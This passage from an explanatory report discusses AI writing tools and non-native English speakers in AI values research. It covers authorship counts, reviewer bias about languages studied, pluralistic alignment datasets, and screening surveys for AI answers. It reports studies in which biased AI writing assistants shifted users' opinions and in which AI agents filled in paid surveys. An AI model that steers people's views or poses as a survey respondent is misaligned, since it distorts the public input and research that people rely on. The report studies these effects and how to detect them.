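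| Translating the author's own draft | Disclosure required | Borderline | Allowed if word for word | No specific rule |

Grammar correction is allowed everywhere, at least under the written rules. Policies on translation vary the most, although translation could most help the scholars who find English hardest. An exemption for non-native authors would be difficult to run because organizers would have to establish who qualifies, and a detector score cannot distinguish a translated argument from one the AI invented. Organizers could tell the difference from a draft in the author's own language, if someone at the venue can read it or is willing to have it translated.

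The rules may soon change again. *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026*, a workshop in Atlanta on 12–13 December, has invited the program chairs of NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and two other conferences to discuss how to redesign their venues for AI.

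## Who writes research on AI values

FAccT and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) are two of the main venues for research on AI values. If AI writing tools help more non-native English speakers publish there, researchers may start to ask different questions about the values of AI systems. Testing this requires counts of who wrote this research before ChatGPT and who writes it now.

### Authors by country

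*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examines whose data is used in papers from FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the narrow group on whom much psychology research relies. Of the 416 papers FAccT published from 2018 to 2022, the team analysed the 128 with data on people whose country they could identify. Of these, 84% used only people in Western countries, 63% used only Americans, and 7% used only people outside the West.

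Researchers in 20 countries wrote the 128 papers, and the team describes the mix as "65% Western". This probably means that 13 of the countries were Western, since 65% of 20 is exactly 13, and not that 65% of the authors were. A conference with 500 American authors and one author in each of 19 other countries could have the same figure. The baseline is therefore much better evidence of whom FAccT researchers studied than of where they worked.

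In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI, nearly all from 2015 or later, and recorded the country of each first author's institution. First authors at American institutions wrote 337 of the papers (48.7%), compared with 51 from Chinese institutions, 47 from British, 39 from German and 20 from Indian. Authorship was most concentrated in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and tests that specialists in areas such as medicine borrow. First authors in the United States wrote 58.3% of those 319 papers, and first authors in China wrote four (1.3%). China's share was 17.2% in research on bias in language models and other language technology.

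Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives very different figures for 2025. It counts papers with keywords related to responsible AI that were accepted at FAccT, AIES and four large general AI conferences. Of the 1,521 papers, 812 had authors in China and 394 in the United States. A paper with authors in two countries apparently counts for both. In 2024, the United States led China by 788 to 322.

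"Responsible AI" here includes privacy, explainability and protecting models from attack, and many papers on these topics have little to do with whose values an AI system follows. Only about 270 of the papers came from FAccT and AIES, the two venues devoted to ethics, so at least 540 of China's 812 came from the general conferences. China could therefore lead the total while having few authors at FAccT and AIES.

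The ranking of countries is more familiar in governance research. The review *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) counts publications by the corresponding author's country and puts the United States first, followed by China, Britain and Australia.

Counts by country are harder to find for AI safety and alignment. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, but Silva recorded their topics and methods, not their authors' countries. The corpus behind *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes papers from a list of 35 laboratories, such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A count by country from that corpus would partly reflect which laboratories were on the list.

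| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Septiandri and colleagues | FAccT papers with data on people, 2018–2022 | The number of authors in each country |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Papers on AI bias, mainly from English-language databases | Most work in other languages and in regional journals |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible-AI papers at six conferences | Separate country figures for FAccT and AIES; journals |
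| Silva | Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences | Authors' countries; company reports |

None of these studies covers forums such as LessWrong or counts the authors at workshops on pluralistic alignment. They also rely on publications in English. Counting papers in other languages, such as Chinese-language research on AI ethics, might change the results considerably, as in Amano and colleagues' survey of biologists. Shrestha and colleagues expect that broader coverage would shrink the American lead without reversing it, but have not tested this.

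### Whether AI writing tools have changed the mix

AI writing tools do not explain China's sudden lead well. AI text was already common in computer science abstracts by September 2024, yet the United States still had more than twice as many responsible-AI papers as China that year. Writing tools also do not explain why American output fell by exactly half from 2024 to 2025 while the total grew by 19%. The exact halving may be a coincidence, but a change in how the compilers identified authors' countries could also cause such a sudden shift.

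Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. A decline in migration to the United States may also have contributed. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. If a Chinese researcher stays in Beijing instead of moving to California, she is counted as a Chinese author rather than an American one, even if she writes the same papers in the same English.

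The gains in output from AI are also too small to explain such a shift. Suppose non-native authors write 40% of a field's papers and every author adopts AI. Suppose this raises non-native authors' output by 17% and native authors' by 7%, the two ends of the more credible range of estimates for adopters. For every 100 papers before, the field would then produce 46.8 by non-native authors and 64.2 by native ones, so the non-native share would rise to 42%. In Stanford HAI's data, the share of papers with authors in China rose from 25% to 53%.

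This calculation covers only people who already publish. AI could have a larger effect by bringing in scholars who had given up on writing in English. AIES has had room for newcomers. It accepted 68 of the 237 papers it reviewed in 2023 (29%) and 238 of 748 in 2025 (32%), according to AIES (2025). The organizers attribute the growth to wider interest in the subject but do not break it down by authors' countries, so it is unclear how many of the new authors were non-native speakers.

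A difference-in-differences comparison would be a better test. Papers at FAccT and AIES generally depend more on prose than papers at the large machine-learning conferences. If weak English had been keeping people out, the share of authors from non-English-speaking countries should have grown more at FAccT and AIES after 2022 than at the other conferences. None of these studies makes that comparison.

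### From an easier draft to a new question

AI writing tools can widen the range of questions in AI values research only if several things happen in turn.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps non-native authors write more papers in English | Supported for use of the tools, contested for output | They use AI more than native authors do, but estimates of their extra output are unreliable |
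| Journals and conferences accept more of their papers | Unmeasured | Their rating penalty at ICLR shrank, but no acceptance rates by language group cover both periods |
| The extra papers concern AI values | Unmeasured | Chinese institutions contribute far more to research on language technology than to general fairness research |
| The papers raise questions or views that were missing | Contested | Authors often study people in their own country, but many reuse American data |
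| Other researchers take up those questions | Unmeasured | Among the larger contributors to research on AI bias, China and India have the lowest median citations |

None of these studies measures the whole chain. Evidence on the first link comes largely from biomedicine and evidence on the second from machine learning, and the findings may not hold for ethics. A full study would need to survey authors at a venue such as FAccT about their first language and use of AI, include rejected papers, and compare the questions they study with those in earlier papers.

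Only a small share of any extra submissions would become new research on AI values. If AI led non-native authors to submit 1,000 more papers to large AI conferences, and the conferences accepted 30%, 300 would be published. About 8% of papers at those conferences concern responsible AI, so the increase would include about 24 responsible AI papers, compared with the 1,521 that Stanford HAI counted in 2025. Only some of the 24 would concern values, and fewer still would address a new question.

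In *Whose fairness?*, most of the links in this chain seem to hold. Four of its five authors work at a research centre in Nepal. The authors state that they used AI tools to improve the manuscript's clarity and fluency, and they ask a question that the American-led field had rarely studied empirically. One paper shows that the chain is possible, but not how often it happens.

Researchers often reuse data, which weakens the fourth link. Of the 128 FAccT papers, 90 relied entirely on ready-made datasets. The two most popular contained Americans' incomes and Americans' criminal records. A researcher in Delhi who tests a new fairness method on American incomes adds an author in India to the field but no data about India. When FAccT authors ran their own interviews or surveys, the participants were more often local. Septiandri and colleagues also cite a finding from CHI, the main conference on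 how people use computers, that 81.2% of papers studied people in the country of the authors' institution. New authors will therefore probably add new populations mainly when they can collect their own data, which costs money that an AI writing tool does not provide.

AI editing could also weaken this link if it leads authors to frame their work in more familiar ways, as may have happened in information systems journals.

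### Reviewers' comments on the language studied

Reviewers can penalize a paper about values in Korean or Arabic however well it is written. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar and colleagues describe language-of-study bias, in which a reviewer judges a paper by the language it studies instead of its merit. In one of their examples, a reviewer of a paper explicitly about Korean asked for its method to be tested on Japanese too. The team would have considered the request fair if the paper had claimed that its method worked for many languages. The bias can also be positive, as when a reviewer praises the choice of a rare language without engaging with the research.

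At least three experts in language technology labelled each of 529 comments from conference reviews. They found negative bias in 73, positive bias in 17 and neither in 439. The team then tested six AI models on the same comments and had the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label 15,645 reviews of 7,906 papers.

| Languages studied | Reviews | Reviews with bias | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
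| English only | 12,125 | 0.4% | 43 | 2 |
| One language other than English | 676 | 14.8% | 71 | 31 |
| Chinese only (included in the row above) | 352 | 10.5% | 31 | 6 |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 4.2% | 51 | 31 |
| Several languages, not all named | 595 | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |

The 14.8% includes unearned praise. Counting only negative comments, the rates are 10.5% for papers on one language other than English and 0.35% for papers on English, a thirtyfold difference. If a paper has three reviewers whose comments are independent, the chance of at least one such comment is 28% for the first group and 1% for the second.

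The team sorted the negative comments that the experts had found into four kinds:

- In 62%, the reviewer expected results to hold for other languages, although the authors had never claimed that they would.
- In 16%, the reviewer accepted the research but played down its importance, for example because few people use the language.
- In 12%, the reviewer questioned the choice of language. One asked, "Why restricting it to Sanskrit?"
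- In 9%, the reviewer treated English as the standard against which the authors should have checked their results.

Negative comments were most common for papers presenting new datasets and benchmarks, appearing in 2.2% of reviews, compared with 0.7% for papers on new models. This matters for AI values research because scholars need datasets in a language to study how AI models handle its speakers' values. A Korean scholar can avoid the problem by working on English data, but then her paper is less likely to add a perspective that the research lacks.

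The large-scale figures depend on the judgement of Gemini, which was given only the title, abstract and reviews, whereas the experts could read the whole paper. On the experts' comments, it missed bias more often than it wrongly flagged it. But reviews of papers on Bengali or Greek probably mention language more often, so any false alarms would be concentrated there. The definition of bias may also explain part of the gap. Authors who test a method only on English often present it as general, so it is fair to ask them for other languages, while a paper on Korean usually states its limits.

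The true problem could be larger, because most of the reviews are of accepted papers and the count would miss comments that helped get a paper rejected. The team did not measure whether biased comments lowered scores or led to rejections, and the study covers only language technology.

### Obstacles beyond the manuscript

A newcomer with no co-authors in established research networks may struggle to get her ideas noticed by the people who set the agenda, even if she writes in good English on a welcome topic. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. A handful of authors connected the two communities. In Shrestha and colleagues' data on AI bias, American and British researchers had 29 joint papers, the most of any two countries,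 while researchers in Africa, Latin America and South Asia rarely appeared in the collaboration network.

Companies also help decide what counts as a safety problem. According to Silva, most of the safety policies that leading AI developers publish concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and set no threshold at which discrimination would trigger new safeguards. NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies do cover discrimination. Whatever their language, researchers who want their work to influence these companies have a reason to study the risks that most of the policies concentrate on.

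Many widely used tests of AI models are in English, which can hide how the models perform in other languages. Stanford HAI reports that on a set of Arabic tests, a model from the regional company Arabic.ai scored 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and GPT-5.1 at 0.81. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Mistral Medium 3.1 was right 90% of the time in standard Slovenian but only 53% in a regional dialect. Newer models may do better. Researchers have built tests for many neglected languages, including one that covers 64 African languages, but reviewers may ask scholars who use them for results in English.

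Money and travel also affect who writes this research, though the evidence is thin. The organizers of AIES 2025 thanked sponsors for keeping registration fees low and offered financial support to students, which suggests that cost can keep people away. Visa rules may also stop scholars from attending conferences or taking jobs abroad. Stanford HAI's figures on the fall in migration to the United States cannot confirm this on their own, because they do not separate visa problems from better jobs at home or changes in pay.

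Scholars can influence the research agenda through meetings as well as papers. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include people from Shanghai AI Lab, Huawei and government bodies in South Korea, Japan and India. They have a say in which problems researchers should tackle first. An author in one of those countries might gain more from a colleague's place at such a meeting than from another polished paper.

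### How much an author's country matters

The country where scholars work does not determine their values. Septiandri and his three co-authors worked in Britain, so a count by institution would treat them all as British, but they come from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, and they documented FAccT's reliance on Western data. Native English speakers can study other cultures, and a philosopher in Seoul may agree more with a colleague in Boston than with her neighbours. Septiandri and colleagues found no significant link between the number of countries on a paper's author list and how educated, industrialized, rich or democratic its participants' countries were. But only 32 of the papers had authors in more than one country, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

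Some of the missing views belong to native English speakers. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Most Black Americans grow up speaking English, so no writing tool could have fixed this. Silva blames the field's idea of what counts as a catastrophe. The language models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed papers that discuss race only in the body text, but this is unlikely to change the overall result.

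Where people come from can still affect what they think to ask. Shrestha and colleagues point out that many Westerners read direct eye contact as confidence, while in Japan it can seem disrespectful. An American could learn this and check whether a hiring tool penalizes Japanese candidates for looking away, but someone who grew up in Japan is more likely to think to check. In earlier work on Nepal, some of the same researchers found biases in language models that tests developed elsewhere did not fully capture.

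Counting authors by country roughly measures whose concerns AI values research addresses. Classifying papers by their research questions, as Silva did for race, would measure this more directly.

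## How writing tools and detectors affect the input to pluralistic alignment

Researchers choose the questions in studies of AI values, but many of the people who answer them never publish a paper. Developers train and test models on opinion surveys and on preference data, meaning people's ratings, choices and written answers about how a model should behave. Some of these people write in a second language, often for an hourly wage on a website that screens for AI text. Writing tools and detectors can therefore affect whose values reach AI systems even if the authorship of research papers stays the same.

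### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect differing values when, for example, users ask whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer, such as a full ban, a ban at certain hours and no ban. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
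- A steerable model adopts a perspective on request. If the user wants the view of a shopkeeper whose customers drive, the answer has to follow faithfully from that view.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of residents want a ban, the model supports one in 60% of its answers.

Each kind of pluralistic alignment needs different information from people. To find the Overton window, developers could survey a population, group similar answers and keep those with enough support. With a 5% cut-off, a view held by 6% of people would be dropped if a third of them gave a more common answer instead. To steer a model to a group's perspective, developers need to know in some detail what the group's members think, or the model will produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism depends on getting the share of people who hold each view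 right. Researchers often measure it with tests built from opinion surveys, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used ones.

Standard training tends to reduce this variety, because developers usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train the model towards the average preference, treating disagreement as noise. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that such training makes the spread of a model's answers match the spread of answers in a population less closely.

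### Where the views come from

Pluralistic alignment draws on research papers, preference data, surveys and public deliberation. Papers supply the categories that the other sources use. For example, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. These dimensions now help researchers decide which differences in values a dataset should capture.

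*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to broaden preference data. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies. In late 2023 the participants described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal AI model, and then rated the answers of 21 models in 8,011 conversations, many on controversial subjects. Everyone had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English.

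PRISM also showed that the results depended on who took part. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. When the team simulated letting 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone, non-white Americans tended to get one that suited them less than the model a representative sample chose.

A later collection, Community Alignment, relies much less on English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, gathered it from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their comparison includes HH, an early dataset from Anthropic:

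| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between answers | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People who made them | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

Before building the dataset, the team surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, and had them choose between answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and stressed self-expression. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

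That uniformity limits preference data in any language, because participants can choose only from the answers they are shown. If a grieving user would like a reply that mentions her faith and all four candidates are secular, her choice can't show that preference. With ordinary sampling, only 15% of four-answer sets included a traditional answer. Telling a single model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues used that method for Community Alignment.

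Surveys reach more countries but collect less from each person. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) examines Global Dialogues, which has surveyed about 1,000 people in each of seven waves, in 50 to 70 countries, about their views of AI. The index measures how closely a sample matches the world's population:

score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between sample shares and population shares)

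If a population is 50% rural but the sample is only 30% rural, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.8. Global Dialogues scored above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continents, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, because a thousand people cannot fill that many categories.

Developers can also turn survey answers into preference data. *PLURAL* (2026) describes about 500,000 synthetic examples for 20 countries, generated from a values survey of 92 countries. Training on them brought models up to 27.7% closer to the target countries' values than strong alternatives did, and 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the models' answers more representative of their nations. Because survey respondents tick boxes, they write no prose that an AI tool could polish. However, a model invents the scenarios, so the data leaves out people's own reasons.

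Public deliberation collects people's reasons. Kirk and colleagues cite community assemblies on AI, including a forum that Meta held, and note that people may reach different conclusions in a group than they would alone. In a multilingual assembly, participants would also have to understand one another, so a poor translation could misreport a speaker's opinion and change other people's.

### Getting past the English requirement

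A hypothetical study participant, a nurse in Recife, Brazil, reads English slowly and finds it hard to write. A researcher is asking participants whether chatbots should advise families on end-of-life care. The nurse thinks chatbots should do so only after asking about the family's religion.

A scholar who is not fluent in English could not have joined PRISM or *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents should handle private information. The 599 annotators for *PrivacyAlign* came from more than 20 countries, but all of them had to be fluent in English and have a degree. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the public's opinions about AI with those of practitioners, acknowledges that its English-only survey left out people who are not fluent. Most of its respondents were European millennials.

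AI translation could remove this barrier cheaply by showing the nurse the questions in Portuguese and giving researchers her answers in English. None of these collections measured how many more people would take part with AI translation. Community Alignment's survey used professional translators, so its success does not show that AI translation would have worked as well. AI translation is also likely to be worst in languages with little training data, whose speakers are already the hardest to include.

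Even a perfect translation of a model's English answer may differ from what the model would say in another language. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the models favored secular and self-expressive answers less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. If the nurse rates English answers translated into Portuguese, her ratings may not apply to the answers the same model would have given her in Portuguese.

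### How suggestions change an answer

If the survey stays in English, the nurse may ask an AI tool to help with her answer. The tool could return a fluent paragraph that recommends "balanced and compassionate guidance" but omits her condition about religion.

AI writing suggestions can shift opinions as well as wording. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

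Participants' opinions changed too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Convenience does not fully explain the result, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

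The team deliberately made the assistant one-sided, so it probably had a larger effect than an ordinary writing tool would. But a tool can also be one-sided by accident, as the 21 models' shared bias toward secular values suggests.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up with 2,582 participants, again found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Neuroscience News (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*) that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift.

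One possible reason is that AI suggestions change how people come up with ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which includes logs from 1,291 writing sessions, describes writers who start evaluating the AI's suggestions instead of searching their own memories. The nurse might never recall the family whose faith shaped her view, because she is deciding whether to accept a sentence about compassion.

A tool that only expands or polishes a person's own opinion can still misrepresent it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of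 the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Giving the model a full paragraph instead of a rating roughly halved the average distortion.

This could affect non-native participants more than others, because someone struggling with a second language may well sound hesitant. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded the least confident gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence with AI assistance, compared with 2.6 for those who already sounded confident. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were also 4.1 times as high when the writer had used AI, so a researcher reading the nurse's polished answer would have little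 reason to suspect that anything had been lost.

AI help can also make opinions look more neutral. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues on whether money leads to happiness, extensive use of AI went with nearly 70% more essays that took no side, though only 27 people used it that heavily. The difference may come from the task, since Röttger and colleagues' participants told the model their position or reasons, whereas Abdulhai's could let it answer an open question for them. Either change harms preference data, because artificial neutrality hides disagreement and artificial confidence exaggerates it.

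The effects may spread in a deliberation, because participants read one another's contributions. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where AI had changed this little.

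None of these experiments focused on non-native speakers. Jakesch's participants lived in the United States, Röttger's lived in Britain, and Abdulhai's were all native speakers. Agarwal and colleagues' trial with Indian writers found that suggestions moved their texts towards American ones, but it did not measure their opinions afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to infer that non-native participants are more exposed to such shifts, though these studies did not test it.

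### Screening for AI answers

Researchers have good reason to screen survey responses for AI use. Zulkey (2024) reported in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. Some responses now come from AI agents that complete the whole survey for the payment.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents, respondents from seven survey platforms and 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and few people. The share of respondents who failed at least one of these ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Failing to remove such answers can distort results. Respondents on the worst platform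 rated using AI in surveys as far more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the flagged answers.

But five of the 211 people tested in person (2.4%) also failed. Some of the tests the team rejected flagged more than 16% of real people.

Many screening tools analyse behaviour instead of prose, so they avoid early text detectors' bias against plain non-native English. Prolific checks more than 15 behaviours, including copying, pasting and switching browser tabs. The nurse would do all three if she copied the question into a translator and pasted back an English version of her own answer.

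Other tools could catch her too:

- *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) proposes flagging anyone who copies survey text at least once and pastes outside text at least once. This spares participants who only run their own answers through a grammar checker, but not those who translate the question as well.
- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a program that flags pasted text and answers with too few keystrokes for their length. The researchers then compared the keystrokes with the answers by hand.
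- *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, banned AI and flagged selecting and copying. Participants flagged during the comprehension check could not continue, and the researchers discarded answers flagged later. Someone who copied an unfamiliar English word into a dictionary might trip the same check.

Hidden instructions like those ICML put in its papers also worked well against AI agents in Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests, but they could mislead people who use translation tools. If the nurse copied the survey page into a translator, the hidden request for an unlikely answer could appear in Portuguese as if it were part of the question, and she might follow it.

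Some behavioural tests would not penalize her. The most effective one checked for unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, and pasting unlike a person's. None of the 211 people failed it. A participant who composes slowly in English inside the answer box would look very human on this test.

Nobody appears to have published error rates by language group for these platform checks. Prolific reports an overall false positive rate of 0.6%, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues report an overall rate of 2.4%. Five false positives would be too few to compare language groups anyway. The overall rate could be 0.6% even if the rate among people who use translators were much higher, if few of them were in the test.

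Screening for AI text may usually lose few responses on careful platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of those from a thirteenth. Even a few wrongly dropped answers can be valuable, though. When Kirk and colleagues checked a sample of PRISM's texts for AI writing, a detector gave one comment an 88.1% chance of being AI-generated. The participant had complained that an answer about dinner ignored other cultures' food traditions and that not everything is "US based". Human readers judged that a person had clearly written it. If the team had relied on the detector, it would have dropped the kind of objection that the dataset was meant to collect.

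A false flag can also keep a participant from getting future work. If a researcher rejects a submission, Prolific withholds payment and records the rejection, and participants with too many rejections lose access to further studies. *PrivacyAlign* admitted only people with at least 200 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 99%. With three rejections in 200 submissions, the nurse would have a rate of 98.5% and would no longer qualify.

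### Exclusion and altered answers in numbers

An invented example helps compare the two problems. Researchers ask 500 native and 500 non-native English speakers whether chatbots should advise on end-of-life care. Among the native speakers, 70% say yes, compared with 40% of the non-native speakers. That is 350 + 200 = 550 of the 1,000 people, so true support is 55%.

| What happens | Native speakers saying yes | Non-native speakers saying yes | Measured support |
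|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers unaided | 350 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 55.0% |
| Screening wrongly drops 2% and 10% | 343 of 490 | 180 of 450 | 55.6% |
| AI help shifts some non-native answers | 350 of 500 | 230 of 500 | 58.0% |
| An English requirement keeps out half of the non-native speakers | 350 of 500 | 100 of 250 | 60.0% |

In the screening case, the check is five times as likely to drop an honest non-native speaker as an honest native speaker, yet the total barely changes. Exclusion affects the total only by changing the mix of people. Native speakers rise from 50% to 52.1% of the sample, and with a 30-point gap between the groups, the extra 2.1 percentage points add about 0.6 points to the total. If both groups held the same opinions, dropping people unevenly would not change the total.

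In the third case, 40% of the non-native speakers, or 200 people, use AI help, and support among them rises from 40% to 55%. Their yes answers increase from 80 to 110, which raises overall support by three percentage points. Screening would have to drop about 35% of the non-native speakers to distort the result as much. Conversely, AI help would need to shift support among those 200 people by only a little over three percentage points to distort the result as much as the screening does.

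The 15-point shift is a generous assumption. Jakesch's deliberately biased assistant produced a difference of 10 points, which would raise measured support here to 57%. Ordinary tools may also push people in different directions, leaving total support unchanged while making their reasons more alike.

Altered answers are also harder to notice than missing ones. A researcher who loses 50 non-native participants can count them and restore the balance by giving each group half the weight. This brings the estimate back to 55% if those dropped held the same views as those who remained. The 200 people who used AI leave complete, fluent answers, which the researcher can't correct by weighting without knowing what those people thought before using it. The measured gap between the groups also shrinks from 30 points to 24, and a model steered to represent the non-native speakers would estimate their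 support at 46% instead of 40%.

The last row is a reason not to ban AI help outright. Excluding half of the non-native speakers with an English requirement distorts the total more than including all of them with AI help that changes some of their answers. An imperfect paragraph probably represents the nurse's opinion better than leaving her out, though asking her in Portuguese would be better than either.

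### Remedies and what they cost

Collecting answers in participants' first languages avoids the English requirement and much of the need for AI help. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had professionals translate 60 prompts and their answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Researchers would also need people who can read the replies and check that each question means the same thing in every language. Translation and checking leave less money for recruiting participants. PRISM paid its 1,500 participants £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes, or about £15,750 in total, so even a modest translation budget would have been a large addition. AI translation is cheaper, but researchers would still need bilingual checkers for a sample of the answers.

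Keeping the original beside the AI version makes changes visible. Röttger and colleagues could measure distortion only because their writers had given a rating, bullet points and a paragraph before they saw any AI text. Surveys could do the same on a smaller scale by asking for a yes or no, and a sentence in any language, before offering AI help. In the invented example, recording the yes or no first would have kept the total at 55% however AI changed the prose. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators similarly saw an AI-generated comparison of two answers only after submitting their own judgment and explanation, though they could then revise both. Collecting both versions makes the task longer and gives researchers two texts to protect instead of one, both of which may contain personal details.

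Simpler fixes have worked less well. Röttger and colleagues found that warning writers about AI's distortions did not make them edit more or prefer the AI text less. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help either. Generating several versions and using trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%, so a company selling a writing tool would have little incentive to adopt this method.

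Reporting drop-outs by language group would require one extra question about participants' first language. PRISM already asked about English proficiency. The figures would show whether a check affects groups differently and let other researchers reweight the sample. They would reveal little in small studies, because if a check dropped one of 50 native speakers and five of 50 non-native speakers, the difference could be due to chance. Platforms could pool results across thousands of studies, and only they have enough data to measure error rates for most languages.

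Finally, researchers should not reject anyone on a detector score alone. When researchers suspect an answer but lack concrete evidence, Prolific already advises them to exclude it from the analysis instead of rejecting it. Exclusion leaves the participant's pay and record intact. But Prolific also says that a low authenticity rating can warrant rejection. According to its help pages, participants can dispute a rejection by messaging the researcher, but the nurse would have to write that message, probably in English. On a platform where two in five respondents fail the tests, paying for doubtful answers would mostly reward fraud. Where few fail, a researcher could pay everyone, ask flagged participants how they wrote their answers, and publish the results with and without the flagged answers.
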